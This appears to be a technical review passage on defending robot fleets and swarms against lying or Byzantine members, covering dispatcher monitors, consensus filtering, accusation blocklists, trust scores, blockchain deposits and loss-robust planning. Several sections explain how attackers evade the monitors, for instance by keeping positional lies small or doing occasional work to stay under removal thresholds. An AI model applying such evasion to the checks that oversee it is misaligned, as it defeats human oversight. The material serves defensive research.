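At minute 1, sending the honest vehicle to B appears to take 6 minutes in total, because the attacker seems to be at A. Letting the honest vehicle continue to A appears to take 14, because the attacker would have to cross the whole street. Each time, the dispatcher makes the right choice for the data it has, yet the honest vehicle drives back and forth until both requests expire.

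Without reassignment, the vehicle would keep passenger A and arrive at minute 5. The attacker could hold only B, so the fleet would lose one request instead of two. But the attacker would hold B until the request expired, even if an honest vehicle became free nearby.

In the simulations, too, reassignment was especially vulnerable to informed attackers, who know which honest agents' trips to interrupt. The greedy rule kept agents from turning back and forth, but attackers could still block requests, and the rule did not coordinate the fleet as a whole.

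Limiting reassignment seems a possible compromise. If the dispatcher could turn a vehicle around only twice before a pickup, the loop in the example would end after two minutes, and an honest fleet would probably lose little performance. Francos and colleagues compared only unlimited reassignment with none, so they did not test such a limit.

### Why a short queue can hide endless failure

Researchers who study vehicle fleets often call a dispatch rule stable if the number of waiting requests never grows beyond some limit. Once requests can expire, this test says almost nothing. If at most $\bar\eta$ requests arrive each minute and none waits longer than $\bar w$ minutes, then every request now in the queue arrived during the last $\bar w$ minutes. The number waiting, $O_t$, therefore satisfies

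$$O_t \leq \bar\eta\,\bar w.$$

This bound does not depend on what the vehicles do. If one request arrives each minute and requests are dropped after 30 minutes, the queue stays at 30 and counts as stable even when no vehicle serves any request.

Removing the deadlines doesn't solve the problem, because some passengers then wait far longer than any real customer would. In simulations where requests never expired, the queue leveled off in every configuration, even with 105 attackers and 35 honest vehicles, but it stayed long. Francos and colleagues call this degenerate stability. The queue levels off because each attacker can hold only one request at a time. Once more requests are waiting than the attackers can hold, the rest go to honest vehicles, which can then keep up with new arrivals.

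They propose adding the queue to the number of requests that have expired since the start, $C_t$, and averaging the sum over time:

$$J = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (O_t + C_t)\right]$$

A dispatch rule counts as stable if $J$ is finite. Suppose one request arrives every minute and expires after 30 minutes if it is not served. An honest fleet picks up every passenger after an average of 10 minutes, so about 10 requests are waiting at a time. In a second fleet, attackers cause one request in ten to expire, while the other nine still wait an average of 10 minutes. The average time in the queue is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 = 12$ minutes, so about 12 requests are waiting at a time.

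| | Waiting | Expired so far | Sum | Average of the sum since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fleet, after 1 day | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest fleet, after 4 days | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacked fleet, after 1 day | 12 | 144 | 156 | 84 |
| Attacked fleet, after 4 days | 12 | 576 | 588 | 300 |

An operator who watched only the queue would see it grow from 10 to 12 and stay there, but the new measure continues to rise as long as requests keep expiring.

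With bounded arrivals and deadlines, $J$ is finite exactly when the expected total number of expired requests is finite. The total $C_t$ never falls, so once its expected value exceeds a number $M$, it stays above $M$, and the long-run average is at least $M$. If the expected total grows without bound, this holds for every $M$, so the average is infinite. If the expected total never exceeds some number $B$, the average is at most $\bar\eta\bar w + B$.

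This is a very strict standard. Any fleet that keeps losing requests forever fails it, even if it loses only one a month. If demand is random, surges too large for even an honest fleet will probably keep occurring, so many well-run fleets would fail it too. Simulations lasting a few days can't establish what happens over infinite time. In practice, a fleet described as unstable in these studies is one whose failures were still accumulating at the end of the run, while those of a comparable honest fleet had nearly stopped.

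The measure also does not identify the cause. Francos and colleagues recommend that operators monitor the queue, the number of new failures and the running total together, alongside ordinary figures such as waiting times. They also warn that a deadline has to reflect a real loss from lateness. A blood sample that arrives too late may be useless, whereas hospital equipment that arrives late may still be useful.

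### One attacker among 36 vehicles

In August 2026, Francos, Garces and colleagues reported in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* that a single attacker could destabilize a fleet of 35 honest vehicles under reassignment. They simulated two days of demand 100 times.

The attackers can limit the size of their lies to avoid notice. In most tests, an attacker could report a position at most 10 or 50 percent of the map's diameter away from its true one. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two intersections. Within that limit, the attackers claim as many requests as possible. If several plans claim the same number, they prefer requests that an honest vehicle is about to reach, because that wastes the most driving. If plans are still tied, they choose the one that needs the smallest lies. One attacker was enough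 to do lasting harm when it could lie without limit or over a sufficiently long distance. Attacks with shorter lies also did lasting harm.

The result partly reflects how little slack the fleet had. Its size was based on an estimate that the demand needs 34.6 vehicles, so keeping one of the 35 driving back and forth leaves too few. The real margin was probably larger, because the estimate conservatively assumes that the dispatcher picks vehicles at random. Still, one lying agent may not do the same damage to a fleet with a fifth of its vehicles in reserve.

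"Destabilize" does not mean that service collapsed. The attacker was unusually well informed. It knew every open request and deadline, the position of every honest vehicle, and the dispatcher's rule.

### Comparing positions with completed jobs

To catch such attackers, Francos and colleagues designed a monitor that uses two kinds of evidence.

The first measure is how trustworthy a vehicle's reported position looks. Each minute, the vehicle gets a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor averages the last 67 scores. It labels the vehicle an attacker if the average is below 0.673, cooperative if it is above 0.763, and a suspect if it is in between. Francos and colleagues based the scores on two sets of real GPS recordings with both normal and faked signals, one from an aerial vehicle and one from ground vehicles.

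The second is the vehicle's record. A pickup earns it 0.25 points of credit. It gets 0.25 points of blame if a request expires while assigned to it, and another 0.25 if it should have reached the passenger before the request ended but didn't. Every vehicle starts with one point of each, so after $p$ pickups and $q$ penalties its score is

$$\frac{1 + 0.25\,p}{2 + 0.25\,(p+q)}.$$

The monitor marks it as an attacker if this falls to 0.1 or below with enough statistical confidence.

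Either kind of evidence against a vehicle is enough to remove it permanently, but both kinds must be favorable to clear it. Suspected vehicles keep working while the monitor collects more evidence.

Position evidence exposed large lies fairly early, while records took longer but also exposed attackers whose lies were small. The monitor that used both kinds of evidence left the fewest attackers in service and gave the lowest cost. It removed few honest vehicles, and the version that used only records removed none.

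### How long detection takes

The settings limit how quickly the checks can detect an attacker. The position check can't remove anyone before it has 67 minutes of data, and about 68 new requests arrive in that time. Under the formula, the record check removes an agent only when $q \geq 32 + 9p$. One spoiled request can bring two penalties, so an attacker that never picks anyone up has to spoil at least 16 requests before this check removes it.

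Requests that expire in the meantime are lost, and the rest of the backlog can remain after the attacker is gone. The effect was clearest with rollout, a planner that simulates the next several minutes for each vehicle's possible moves, under many samples of future demand, and picks the move with the lowest expected cost. As long as an attacker is in the fleet, the simulations treat it as a working vehicle, so the plans are wrong from the start. Without the monitor, rollout lost its usual advantage over plain reassignment.

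Removing the attackers didn't always repair the damage. With a 10-minute horizon, cancellations could keep accumulating after the attackers were gone, while longer horizons let the fleet recover. In a further test with 49 honest vehicles, one attacker and a 30-minute horizon, rollout did better than plain reassignment when both used the monitor. Spare vehicles seem to help a fleet clear the backlog that builds up before detection, but the test doesn't show whether they would have been enough without the monitor.

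### Attackers that lie less or work a little

An attacker can defeat the position check by reporting false positions close to its true ones. In the simulation, a vehicle's expected score falls in proportion to the distance between its true and reported positions. If that distance never exceeds 10 percent of the diameter, the vehicle loses at most a tenth of the difference between a typical honest score and a typical fake one. If honest vehicles average 0.763, the attacker would average at least 0.69 even if fully faked signals scored zero. That average is above the removal threshold, though the attacker's score could still fall below it for a while by chance.

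Detection would then depend on the vehicle's record, which an attacker can improve by doing some work. Since each pickup offsets nine penalties, a vehicle that served one passenger for every four it abandoned would never reach the removal threshold. It would do less harm than a vehicle that abandoned every passenger, but it could continue indefinitely. Francos and colleagues didn't test such attackers and name them as an important subject for future work.

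The generous threshold is meant to protect honest vehicles. In the street example, the honest vehicle was on its way to both passengers and reached neither, so the rules would penalize it too, but its pickups elsewhere protect it from removal. A stricter threshold would catch more part-time saboteurs but also make it easier for an attacker to get honest vehicles removed.

Honest vehicles may be removed more often on real streets than in the simulation. About one honest position score in four falls below the removal threshold, and averaging 67 scores makes false removals rare only if the errors are mostly independent. The simulation draws each score separately, but a real vehicle that spends an hour among tall buildings may get bad readings the whole time. In a fleet of 35 with no spare capacity, permanently removing one honest vehicle could be enough to start a backlog.

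The position check also needs a reference position to compare with the reported one. The simulation used the vehicle's true position, which no operator has. A real monitor would need an independent source, such as roadside cameras or a second positioning system, and would be at most as reliable as that source. Even a perfect monitor would show only that a position is false, not who falsified it. An outsider could therefore get an honest vehicle expelled by faking the satellite signals around it. Temporary suspension, which Francos and colleagues list as an alternative, would be safer than permanent removal in such cases.

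### What carries over to teams without a dispatcher

The attack carries over most directly to methods in which each robot calculates the whole team's assignment from its teammates' reported positions, such as DMCHBA. Each robot acts as its own dispatcher, and a false position misleads them all. Without a central dispatcher, the attacker can also report different positions to different teammates, so that they calculate different assignments.

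In CBBA and similar auctions, robots calculate their own bids, so an attacker can send a false one. Requiring each bid to match the bidder's reported position would stop attackers who falsify only the bid, but others would falsify both. The auction would then need a way to verify positions, as the dispatcher does.

An attacker can turn vehicles back and forth only if the team reopens tasks that robots are already traveling to. CBBA doesn't reopen them if the robots negotiate once and then carry out the plan. But many teams negotiate again as new tasks appear, and each new round gives an attacker another chance to take a task from a robot that has nearly reached it. Letting robots keep tasks they are close to starting should limit the damage here too, with the same loss of flexibility.

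The argument about queues holds for any allocator because it depends only on arrivals and deadlines. Failures are harder to count without a central record. A robot that has lost contact may never receive notice of a task, and two robots may both count the same expired task. If customers or sensors create the tasks, they could keep the count by recording whether each of their own requests was met.

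The monitor is the hardest part to decentralize because it needs the complete history of every request, and there may be no single robot that has it. Lost messages make monitoring harder still, since a robot whose completion reports don't arrive looks just like one that abandons its tasks. Unlike a distant dispatcher, neighbors can sometimes see or measure whether a teammate is where it claims to be, but they can also lie about what they observe.

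The robots would also have to agree on whom to exclude. If only half the team distrusts an attacker, that half treats the attacker's tasks as free while the other half treats them as taken. Some of those tasks may still get done, since at least one robot is willing to bid on them. The danger is greater when the team distrusts an honest robot, because two robots may then do the same job.

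## Malicious members and fake identities

A team without a dispatcher has to decide which messages to believe. Suppose the highest bid wins and robot 3 bids 40 for a task. Its teammates need to know whether robot 3 really sent the bid, whether they have all recorded the same number, and whether the number is accurate. A defense that checks one of these may not check the others.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
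|---|---|---|
| Authenticated bid | The holder of robot 3's signing key sent it | Robot 3 bids 40 to one neighbor and 5 to another |
| Agreed bid | All honest robots have recorded the same bid | Robot 3 never starts the task |
| True bid | The task is worth 40 if robot 3 does it, and its software will carry it out | Robot 3 breaks down on the way |

A hacked robot still has its signing key and can follow the bidding rules exactly, so the other robots can authenticate a false bid and agree on it. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) calls it a fundamental limitation of distributed algorithms that nobody can detect an agent changing its starting value if only that agent knows the value and it behaves normally afterward. This limitation applies to auctions because an agent's starting value is its bid.

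Researchers have tested the main defenses on averaging, target tracking, clock synchronization and similar problems, without counting duplicated or abandoned tasks. The defenses' effects on task allocation must therefore be inferred from the rules. The monitors for false positions did protect an allocator, but they relied on a central dispatcher.

### The price of exact agreement

Agreement is difficult because a Byzantine robot can send different messages to different neighbors. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) gives the classic condition for exact agreement despite $f$ Byzantine robots. The team needs at least $3f+1$ members, and the network must stay connected after the loss of any $2f$ of them. A team of four can therefore tolerate one Byzantine robot only if every robot is in direct contact with all the others. Tolerating two requires at least seven robots, each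 with at least five neighbors.

Signatures relax the requirement on team size because they let a robot prove what another robot told it. Radio also helps, since all neighbors within range normally hear the same transmission. Researchers call an attacker that has to send everyone the same message "malicious" instead of "Byzantine". An attacker with a directional antenna could still send different messages to different neighbors.

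### Averaging without the extremes

Robots often need to agree on the value of something they can all measure, such as the length of a queue. In the usual method, each robot repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' numbers. One attacker can pull the whole team to any value by holding its own number at that value.

The Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm (W-MSR), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyze in detail, limits this influence. The designer chooses $F$, the number of attackers to tolerate. At every time step, each robot does the following:

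1. It collects its neighbors' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $F$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the $F$ lowest of the values below its own.
3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the ones it kept, $x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in \text{kept}} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

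Suppose $F=1$, and a robot with the value 10 receives 8, 9, 11, 12 and 100. It discards 100 and 8. With equal weights, its new value is 10.5, whereas averaging all six values would give 25. The robot discards the 8, even though an honest robot sent it, because it doesn't know whether the false value is the high one or the low one.

If at most $F$ of a robot's neighbors are attackers, any false value above all the honest ones is among the $F$ highest, so the robot discards it. The same holds for false values below all the honest ones. The honest robots' values therefore always stay within their starting range, whatever the network's structure.

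Agreement is harder to guarantee. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight robots in two groups of four, where each robot hears its three groupmates and two robots from the other group. Suppose one group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With $F=1$, each robot discards one of the two outside values and uses the other. The groups move to 2 and 8, then to 3.2 and 6.8, and the gap keeps shrinking by 40 percent per step. With $F=2$, each robot discards both outside values, and the groups stay at 0 and 10 forever, even with no attacker.

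A property called robustness prevents this. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot that hears at least $r$ robots outside its group. W-MSR reaches agreement on any $(2F+1)$-robust network, even if every robot has up to $F$ Byzantine neighbors. The robot with $2F+1$ outside neighbors hears at least $F+1$ honest ones, so if their values are all above or all below its own, it can't discard them all.

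| Attackers tolerated ($F$) | Neighbors each robot needs, at least | Smallest possible team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 21 | 41 |

If the whole team has at most $F$ attackers and each sends everyone the same value, a weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient. For any two groups of robots, either every robot in one group must hear from at least $F+1$ robots outside its own group, or at least $F+1$ robots across the two groups must do so.

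Counting neighbors doesn't establish robustness. Each robot in the eight-robot network has five neighbors, and the network stays connected after the loss of any four robots, yet it fails with $F=2$. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes this level of connectivity as sufficient, but the example shows that it isn't. The definition of robustness covers every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check it in an arbitrary network. A designer can instead start with a small robust network and add robots that each hear at least $2F+1$ existing members. Relaying messages over several hops reduces the number of direct links needed.

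LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 robots with starting values between 0 and 1, in which the robot with the most links was an attacker. When the other robots used plain averaging, the attacker drove their values outside that range and prevented agreement. When they used W-MSR, they agreed on a value within the range. Removing about half of the links in nine of every ten steps slowed this agreement but did not prevent it.

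But the attacker could still bring the whole team to any value between 0 and 1 by holding that value itself. Suppose honest robots measure a queue at between 20 and 30 items and send help when the agreed length reaches 25. One attacker can then report a plausible length and still decide whether they send help.

W-MSR is therefore most useful when the honest measurements are close together and any value between them would be acceptable. It could supply shared facts, such as a target's position, to an allocator like DMCHBA, in which each robot calculates the whole team's assignment from the same data. However, the robots' values converge only gradually, and if the robots stop early with slightly different numbers, a near-tie could still lead them to different assignments. *Resilient Quantized Consensus* (Yuan and Ishii, 2025) studies a version that removes these small differences by using whole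 numbers, and that also allows for delayed messages and robots that update at different times.

### Why an auction can't discard the highest bid

An auction needs the maximum bid to choose a winner, because the average may be a number that nobody bid. A robot may honestly make the highest bid because it is next to the task. In CBAA, as Lott and Honary implement it, robots pass on the highest bid they hear, so a single bid, honest or false, can reach the whole team through one chain of neighbors.

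Suppose four honest robots can all communicate with one another and bid 20, 12, 11 and 9 for a task. Each discards the highest bid above its own, then takes the maximum of those left. The robot that bid 20 hears no higher bid and believes it has won. The other three discard the 20, so the robot that bid 12 also believes it has won, and the remaining two record 12 as the winning bid. Further exchanges don't change this, so two robots do the same task.

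If an attacker bids 1,000, the rule works because every honest robot discards that bid and settles on 20. The rule fails when no false bid is the highest, so an attacker could cause duplicate work just by staying silent.

Nakamura, Ishii and Dibaji (2021), in *Resiliency against malicious agents in maximum-based consensus*, adapt the discarding rule to agreement on a maximum. Under their conditions on the network, the honest agents agree in finite time, while averaging only approaches agreement. However, they may not reach the true maximum, so in an auction a worse bidder could get the task. The robots would also have to keep the winner's name attached to the bid, or they could agree on a bid of 12 without agreeing on who made it.

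Discarding outlying reports also relies on several robots reporting the same quantity, which doesn't happen with bids. If several robots can see a target, one false position stands out from the rest. But when a bid depends on a robot's remaining battery charge, only that robot can report the charge, so its teammates can't outvote a false report.

### Accusations that build a shared blocklist

Wardega and colleagues' Decentralized Blocklist Protocol uses accusations instead of discarding extreme values. A robot that observes misbehavior accuses the robot responsible in a signed message, which the others forward through the whole team. In a search for a moving target, for example, a robot can accuse a teammate of a false report if it has a clear view of the reported location and the target isn't there.

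Attackers can also make accusations. If honest robots never accuse each other, every accusation involves at least one attacker, but other robots may not know whether that is the accuser or the accused. Each robot therefore draws a graph with a line between the two robots in each accusation. It then finds a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of lines that share no robot, and ignores later reports from every robot those lines connect.

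In one of Wardega and colleagues' examples, two of the seven robots, 1 and 6, are attackers that report false target positions. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both. Robot 0 goes to the position robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it, and robot 5 does the same with robot 6. The matching pairs 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, so the team blocks those four and trusts robots 2, 4 and 5. Two of the blocked robots, 0 and 3, are honest, but they can still follow the target and forward messages.

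This method limits the harm from false accusations. An attacker that accuses everyone can still appear in only one pair, so it can get at most one honest robot removed along with it. The method catches all the attackers only if accusations link every group of $k$ attackers to at least $k$ honest robots. If robot 3 were the only robot to accuse attackers 1 and 6, and they accused nobody, the matching would contain one pair and one attacker would remain.

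Wardega and colleagues simulated three applications.

| Application | Attackers / honest robots | What the attackers did | After the team blocked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving target | 100 / 200 | Reported false target positions | Almost no tracking error |
| Synchronizing clocks | 45 / 100 | Sent times 1,000 steps ahead | Errors returned to normal |
| Estimating positions | 50 / 120 | Shifted their reported positions by up to 20 meters in each direction | Errors returned to normal |

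In the first two tests, the blocklists were complete within a few hundred time steps, but the attackers could mislead the team until then. W-MSR did badly in both tests. With $F$ set to the true number of attackers, too few robots had enough neighbors for new information to spread. With $F$ set to 15 for tracking and 10 for clocks, some information spread, but the attackers' influence never disappeared. The tracking test was also extreme for W-MSR. If 100 attackers can send each neighbor a different value, W-MSR's condition requires at least 201 honest robots, so the test's 200 would be too few even if every robot could communicate with every other.

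The clock test most resembles an auction, because robots adopted the largest time they heard. Half of the honest robots were anchors, which could read the correct time and accused any robot that reported a later one. Bidders have no such reference, because a robot can't calculate the highest honest bid a teammate could make unless it knows that teammate's position, battery and route.

An allocation team could accuse a robot that signs two contradictory bids or reports a task as finished when a teammate can see it isn't. Abandoned tasks are harder to judge, because completion reports can get lost. If an honest teammate accuses a robot whose report went missing, the team may block both. Wardega and colleagues leave such mistaken accusations to future work.

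Blocking honest robots also does more harm in task allocation. When the protocol catches every attacker, it blocks an equal number of honest robots, bringing the total blocked to 100 of the 200 robots in the tracking test. In the clock test, only anchors could make accusations, so if the attackers accused nobody, the team must have blocked 45 of its 50 anchors. One anchor's correct reading can still serve everyone, but a team that ignores a robot's bids loses that robot's work. In a team of ten with two attackers, blocking both attackers and two honest robots would leave only six able to win tasks. A gentler rule could let blocked robots take the tasks that nobody else wants.

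The protocol doesn't require knowing the number of attackers in advance, but it does require a fixed membership, a central authority that issues each robot's key, and a network in which messages still reach all honest robots if the attackers refuse to forward them. It can also generate heavy traffic. In the tracking test, each of the 100 attackers could accuse 299 other robots, and if every honest robot forwarded each accusation once, they would make about six million broadcasts in total. Wardega and colleagues measured errors and blocklist sizes, but not traffic. A blocked robot can also still physically obstruct others, for example by standing in a doorway. Wardega and colleagues cite another proposal in which honest robots surround a misbehaving one and impede its movement.

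### Radio signals as evidence of identity

An attacker can use Sybil identities to get around W-MSR's limit of $F$ attackers. In the earlier example with $F=1$, if the attacker sends 100 under two names, the robot receives 8, 9, 11, 12, 100 and 100, discards only one of the 100s, and gets an average of 28.4. Keys from a central authority prevent this if the attacker can't steal or register extra ones, but a team that accepts newcomers may have no such authority.

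Wardega and colleagues credit Stephanie Gil and colleagues with first proposing, in 2017, that robots use radio signals to detect Sybil identities. A signal reaches the receiver directly and by reflecting off walls and other objects, in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's location. If messages from five supposed robots arrive in the same pattern, they probably come from one radio. But two honest robots close together may also produce similar patterns, so a single message is weak evidence. Later work used the technique in flocking, where robots try to move together.

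Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, show how robots can act before they have enough evidence. Each message comes with a trust value between 0 and 1, where values above 1/2 suggest a legitimate sender. A robot subtracts 1/2 from each value, adds up the results for each neighbor, and trusts that neighbor as long as the total isn't negative. With values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.1 to −0.1, and the robot stops trusting that neighbor after the third message.

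Each robot then updates its value by the rule

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t)\,\bar{x}_i(t)$$

where $x_i(0)$ is its own starting value and $\bar{x}_i(t)$ is the average of its current value and those of the neighbors it trusts. The weight $\lambda_t$ falls over time. With $\lambda_t = e^{-0.05t}$, the starting value has a weight of 61 percent at step 10, 8 percent at step 50 and less than 1 percent at step 100. The robot therefore listens least to others when it is most likely to misjudge them.

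If trust values average a distance $E$ from 1/2, above it for legitimate neighbors and below it for malicious ones, the chance of misjudging a neighbor after $n$ messages is at most $e^{-2E^2n}$. In Ballotta and colleagues' simulation, $E$ was 0.10 for legitimate vehicles and about 0.07 for malicious ones. At those values, the formula guarantees an error rate below 1 percent only after about 230 messages from a legitimate vehicle or 450 from a malicious one. Classification can be much faster in practice, and in one run the vehicles had identified everyone correctly soon after step 50.

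In the simulation, two platoons of five vehicles merged and had to agree on a speed while three malicious vehicles kept sending the same false value. When $\lambda_t$ fell more slowly, the result was closer to the speed the honest vehicles would have chosen without the malicious ones, but agreement took longer. An older method, which collected evidence for 50 steps and then trusted its classifications completely, ended much farther from that speed because it started relying on them slightly too soon.

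Ballotta and colleagues prove that their method tolerates any number of malicious robots, as long as the honest robots form a connected network of their own and the trust values are right on average. Its main drawbacks are that it takes longer and needs radios that can measure how signals arrive. The simulation drew its trust values from a formula, so it didn't test whether real radios can supply good ones.

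Robots in an auction could use the trust totals to ignore bids from suspicious neighbors. The gradual shift from a robot's own value to its neighbors' is harder to apply to auctions, because a robot either takes a task or doesn't. It could keep its own choice of task until it had enough evidence to accept a rival's bid, but two honest robots might then both start the same task.

Radio evidence can expose a robot that bids under two names to get around a one-task limit, but it can't show whether a bid is true. A hacked robot that uses one name and its own radio can pass the check and still send a false bid.

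Another approach relies on a few protected robots. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) cites a proof that tolerating any number of attackers requires a connected dominating set, a linked group of robots with at least one member next to every robot outside it. The group can help only if its members are secure, and Ballotta and colleagues warn that securing even a few robots may be expensive or infeasible.

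### Blockchains and tokens

A blockchain is a shared record that each robot stores and extends in blocks. Robots can apply a common rule by running the same program, called a smart contract, on this record. The record helps the team agree on which bids robots sent and in what order, and it makes contradictory bids visible.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, require robots to spend tokens to submit information. A robot gets tokens back if the blockchain's smart contract accepts its information. A robot that keeps sending bad information runs out of tokens and loses its influence. The researchers tested this with real and simulated robots that estimated what fraction of a floor's tiles were white.

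The test suits the method because every robot can measure the same floor, so a contract can reject estimates far from the rest. In an auction, the same contract could penalize the robot closest to a task because its bid is unusually good. The contract could instead hold a deposit on each task, as an auction center could. If a robot starts with 10 tokens and each task requires a deposit of 2, a saboteur could abandon five tasks before it ran out. Honest robots would also lose deposits when they broke down, and an attacker that could register new identities might get new tokens for each one.

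*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) studies swarms that robots can join and leave. Its simulated robots also estimate a shared quantity, and they vote on which robots to remove. They assess each other's recent estimates every 500 time steps (about 8 minutes), or sooner if the contract triggers it. A robot that abandoned a task every two minutes could spoil four tasks in those 8 minutes.

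The study includes "smart" Byzantine robots that exploit the open contract. They can read how it detects outliers, and they try to pull the estimate toward zero without being flagged. They also reverse the voting rule to target honest robots. Once attackers have driven the estimate to zero, honest newcomers can't restore it, because the contract now treats the correct value as the outlier. Attackers therefore have to be removed before they control the estimate that the contract uses to judge other robots.

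The simulated blockchain uses proof of authority, in which approved robots take turns adding blocks. It relies on an honest majority among those robots, and the contract may tolerate fewer attackers than the blockchain does. Every robot also has to store and exchange the blocks. In the 2026 study, robots could communicate only within 13 centimeters, so information spread as they met. If two groups separate, each can extend its own copy of the record, and when they meet again, they have to discard one version. A bid that one group had accepted may then disappear from the record after the winner has set out.

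Even a complete record can't show whether a robot did its work. If the robot itself reports completion, a saboteur can get its deposit back with one false message. A second robot could inspect the result, but that requires another trip, and the second robot might lie too. Some tasks, such as deliveries, offer better evidence, because the contract could hold the deposit until the recipient signs for the parcel.

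## Assigning spare robots against worst-case losses

Blocklists, trust scores and deposits all need evidence, so an attacker usually spoils some tasks before the team excludes it. A planner can instead choose assignments from the start that will still work if the team loses some robots. This doesn't require predicting which robots will fail, or whether the cause will be an attack, a broken camera or an empty battery.

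### The worst-case removal problem

Suppose each robot can follow one of several routes, and $f(S)$ is the value of the chosen routes $S$, such as the number of targets the robots see. An adversary looks at the plan and removes up to $k$ robots, picking those whose loss does the most harm. The planner's problem is

$$\max_{S}\ \min_{A\subseteq S,\ |A|\le k} f(S\setminus A)$$

where $A$ contains the routes of the removed robots. With $k=0$, this is ordinary planning.

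Exhaustive search quickly becomes infeasible. Twenty robots with five routes each have about 95 trillion possible plans, and for each plan there are 38,760 ways to remove six robots.

*Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) gave the first fast algorithm with a guarantee for any number of losses. An earlier method by Orlin and colleagues guaranteed about 29 percent of the best value on very large problems, but it allowed only about 14 losses among 100 selected sensors. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments* (Zhou and Tokekar, 2021) describes how later work applied the 2017 approach to target tracking, and then to robots that can communicate only with their neighbors.

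### Setting aside the likely targets

Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Active Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, adapted the algorithm to teams in which each robot takes one route:

1. The planner values every route on its own, ignoring teammates.
2. It assigns the most valuable route to its robot, then the most valuable route of any other robot, and so on until $k$ robots have routes. These robots are the "bait", a guess at which ones the adversary will remove.
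3. It plans for the remaining robots as if the bait didn't exist, each time adding the route with the largest marginal gain.
4. It sends out the whole team, including the bait.

Suppose there are two drones and $k=1$. Drone 1 can watch only a market square, where it sees 10 targets. Drone 2 can watch the same square from a worse angle and see 9 of those 10, or it can watch a side street with 2 other targets. An ordinary greedy planner sends drone 1 to the square and drone 2 to the street, because a second drone at the square would add nothing. The robust planner makes drone 1 the bait and ignores its coverage when placing drone 2, so it sends drone 2 to the square as well.

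| Plan | Targets seen with no loss | Without drone 1 | Without drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Robust | 10 | 9 | 10 |

One removal can cost the greedy plan 10 of its 12 targets, but it can cost the robust plan only 1 of its 10.

### What the algorithm guarantees

If the adversary takes the bait, the other robots already have a good plan of their own. If it removes one of them instead, a bait robot survives whose route is worth at least as much on its own. The weak point is overlap, since the surviving bait may see only what other robots already see. Curvature measures how bad this overlap can get:

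$$\nu = 1-\min_{S}\,\min_{s\in S}\frac{f(S)-f(S\setminus\{s\})}{f(s)}$$

The fraction is the share of its stand-alone value that a route keeps once the other routes are in the plan. If every route keeps at least 80 percent of its value in every allowed plan, $\nu$ is at most 0.2. If a route is completely redundant in some allowed plan, $\nu$ is 1.

For a team of $n$ robots, the algorithm achieves at least this fraction of the best possible value after the worst removal:

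$$\frac{1}{2}\max\left(1-\nu,\ \frac{1}{1+k},\ \frac{1}{n-k}\right)$$

The guarantee is 40 percent with a curvature of 0.2, but only 10 percent with a curvature of 1, ten robots and four losses.

Curvature is 1 in the two-drone example because drone 2 adds nothing when both drones watch the square. Curvature is also 1 whenever one robot can fully duplicate another's view, and such a robot makes a good backup. The guarantee is therefore weakest where spare robots are most useful, although the algorithm finds the best plan in this example.

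The 2017 version, which selects items such as sensors without a limit of one per robot, has a somewhat stronger bound and is exact at zero curvature. Tzoumas and colleagues write that it guarantees at least 29 percent for any curvature up to 0.71. But when many items may fail, their formula gives only about 21 percent at 0.71, and at least 29 percent only when curvature is about 0.61 or lower.

### Tests on target tracking

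In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, six drones with four possible routes each tracked 30 to 60 targets, and an attacker disabled three or four of their cameras. The robust plans performed nearly as well as the best plans found by exhaustive search, and better than greedy or random ones. In one setting with 30 targets, the drones tracked about 14 after the worst possible attack, 17 after an attack chosen by a greedy rule, and 18 after a random one. Under random attacks, the greedy planner did about as well as the robust one. The robust planner's advantage therefore depends on an attacker that chooses well which cameras to disable, and it may help little against ordinary breakdowns.

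Ishat-E-Rabban and Tokekar (2020), in *Failure-Resilient Coverage Maximization with Multiple Robots*, found two ways to improve on these plans. Their simpler method plans for one robot at a time, starting with the robot whose routes together cover the fewest targets. This tends to spread coverage more evenly, so losing any one robot reduces coverage less. The method was slightly more accurate than the bait method and much faster. But it does not explicitly plan for losses, and in the two-drone example it would choose the fragile greedy plan.

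The other method starts with a complete plan and changes one robot's route at a time, keeping any change that improves the estimated result after an attack. In the example, it would move drone 2 from the street to the square. In tests with 15 robots, it was the most accurate method and took about as long as the bait method. It estimates the damage with a greedy attack because finding the worst attack on a given plan is itself NP-hard.

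### Planning in local groups

The algorithm as described needs every robot's routes in one place. *Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning* (Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2019) divides the team into groups whose members can all communicate with each other. The robots form these groups in three rounds of messages with their neighbors. Each group then runs the bait algorithm on its own, so the method works even if the groups can't communicate with each other.

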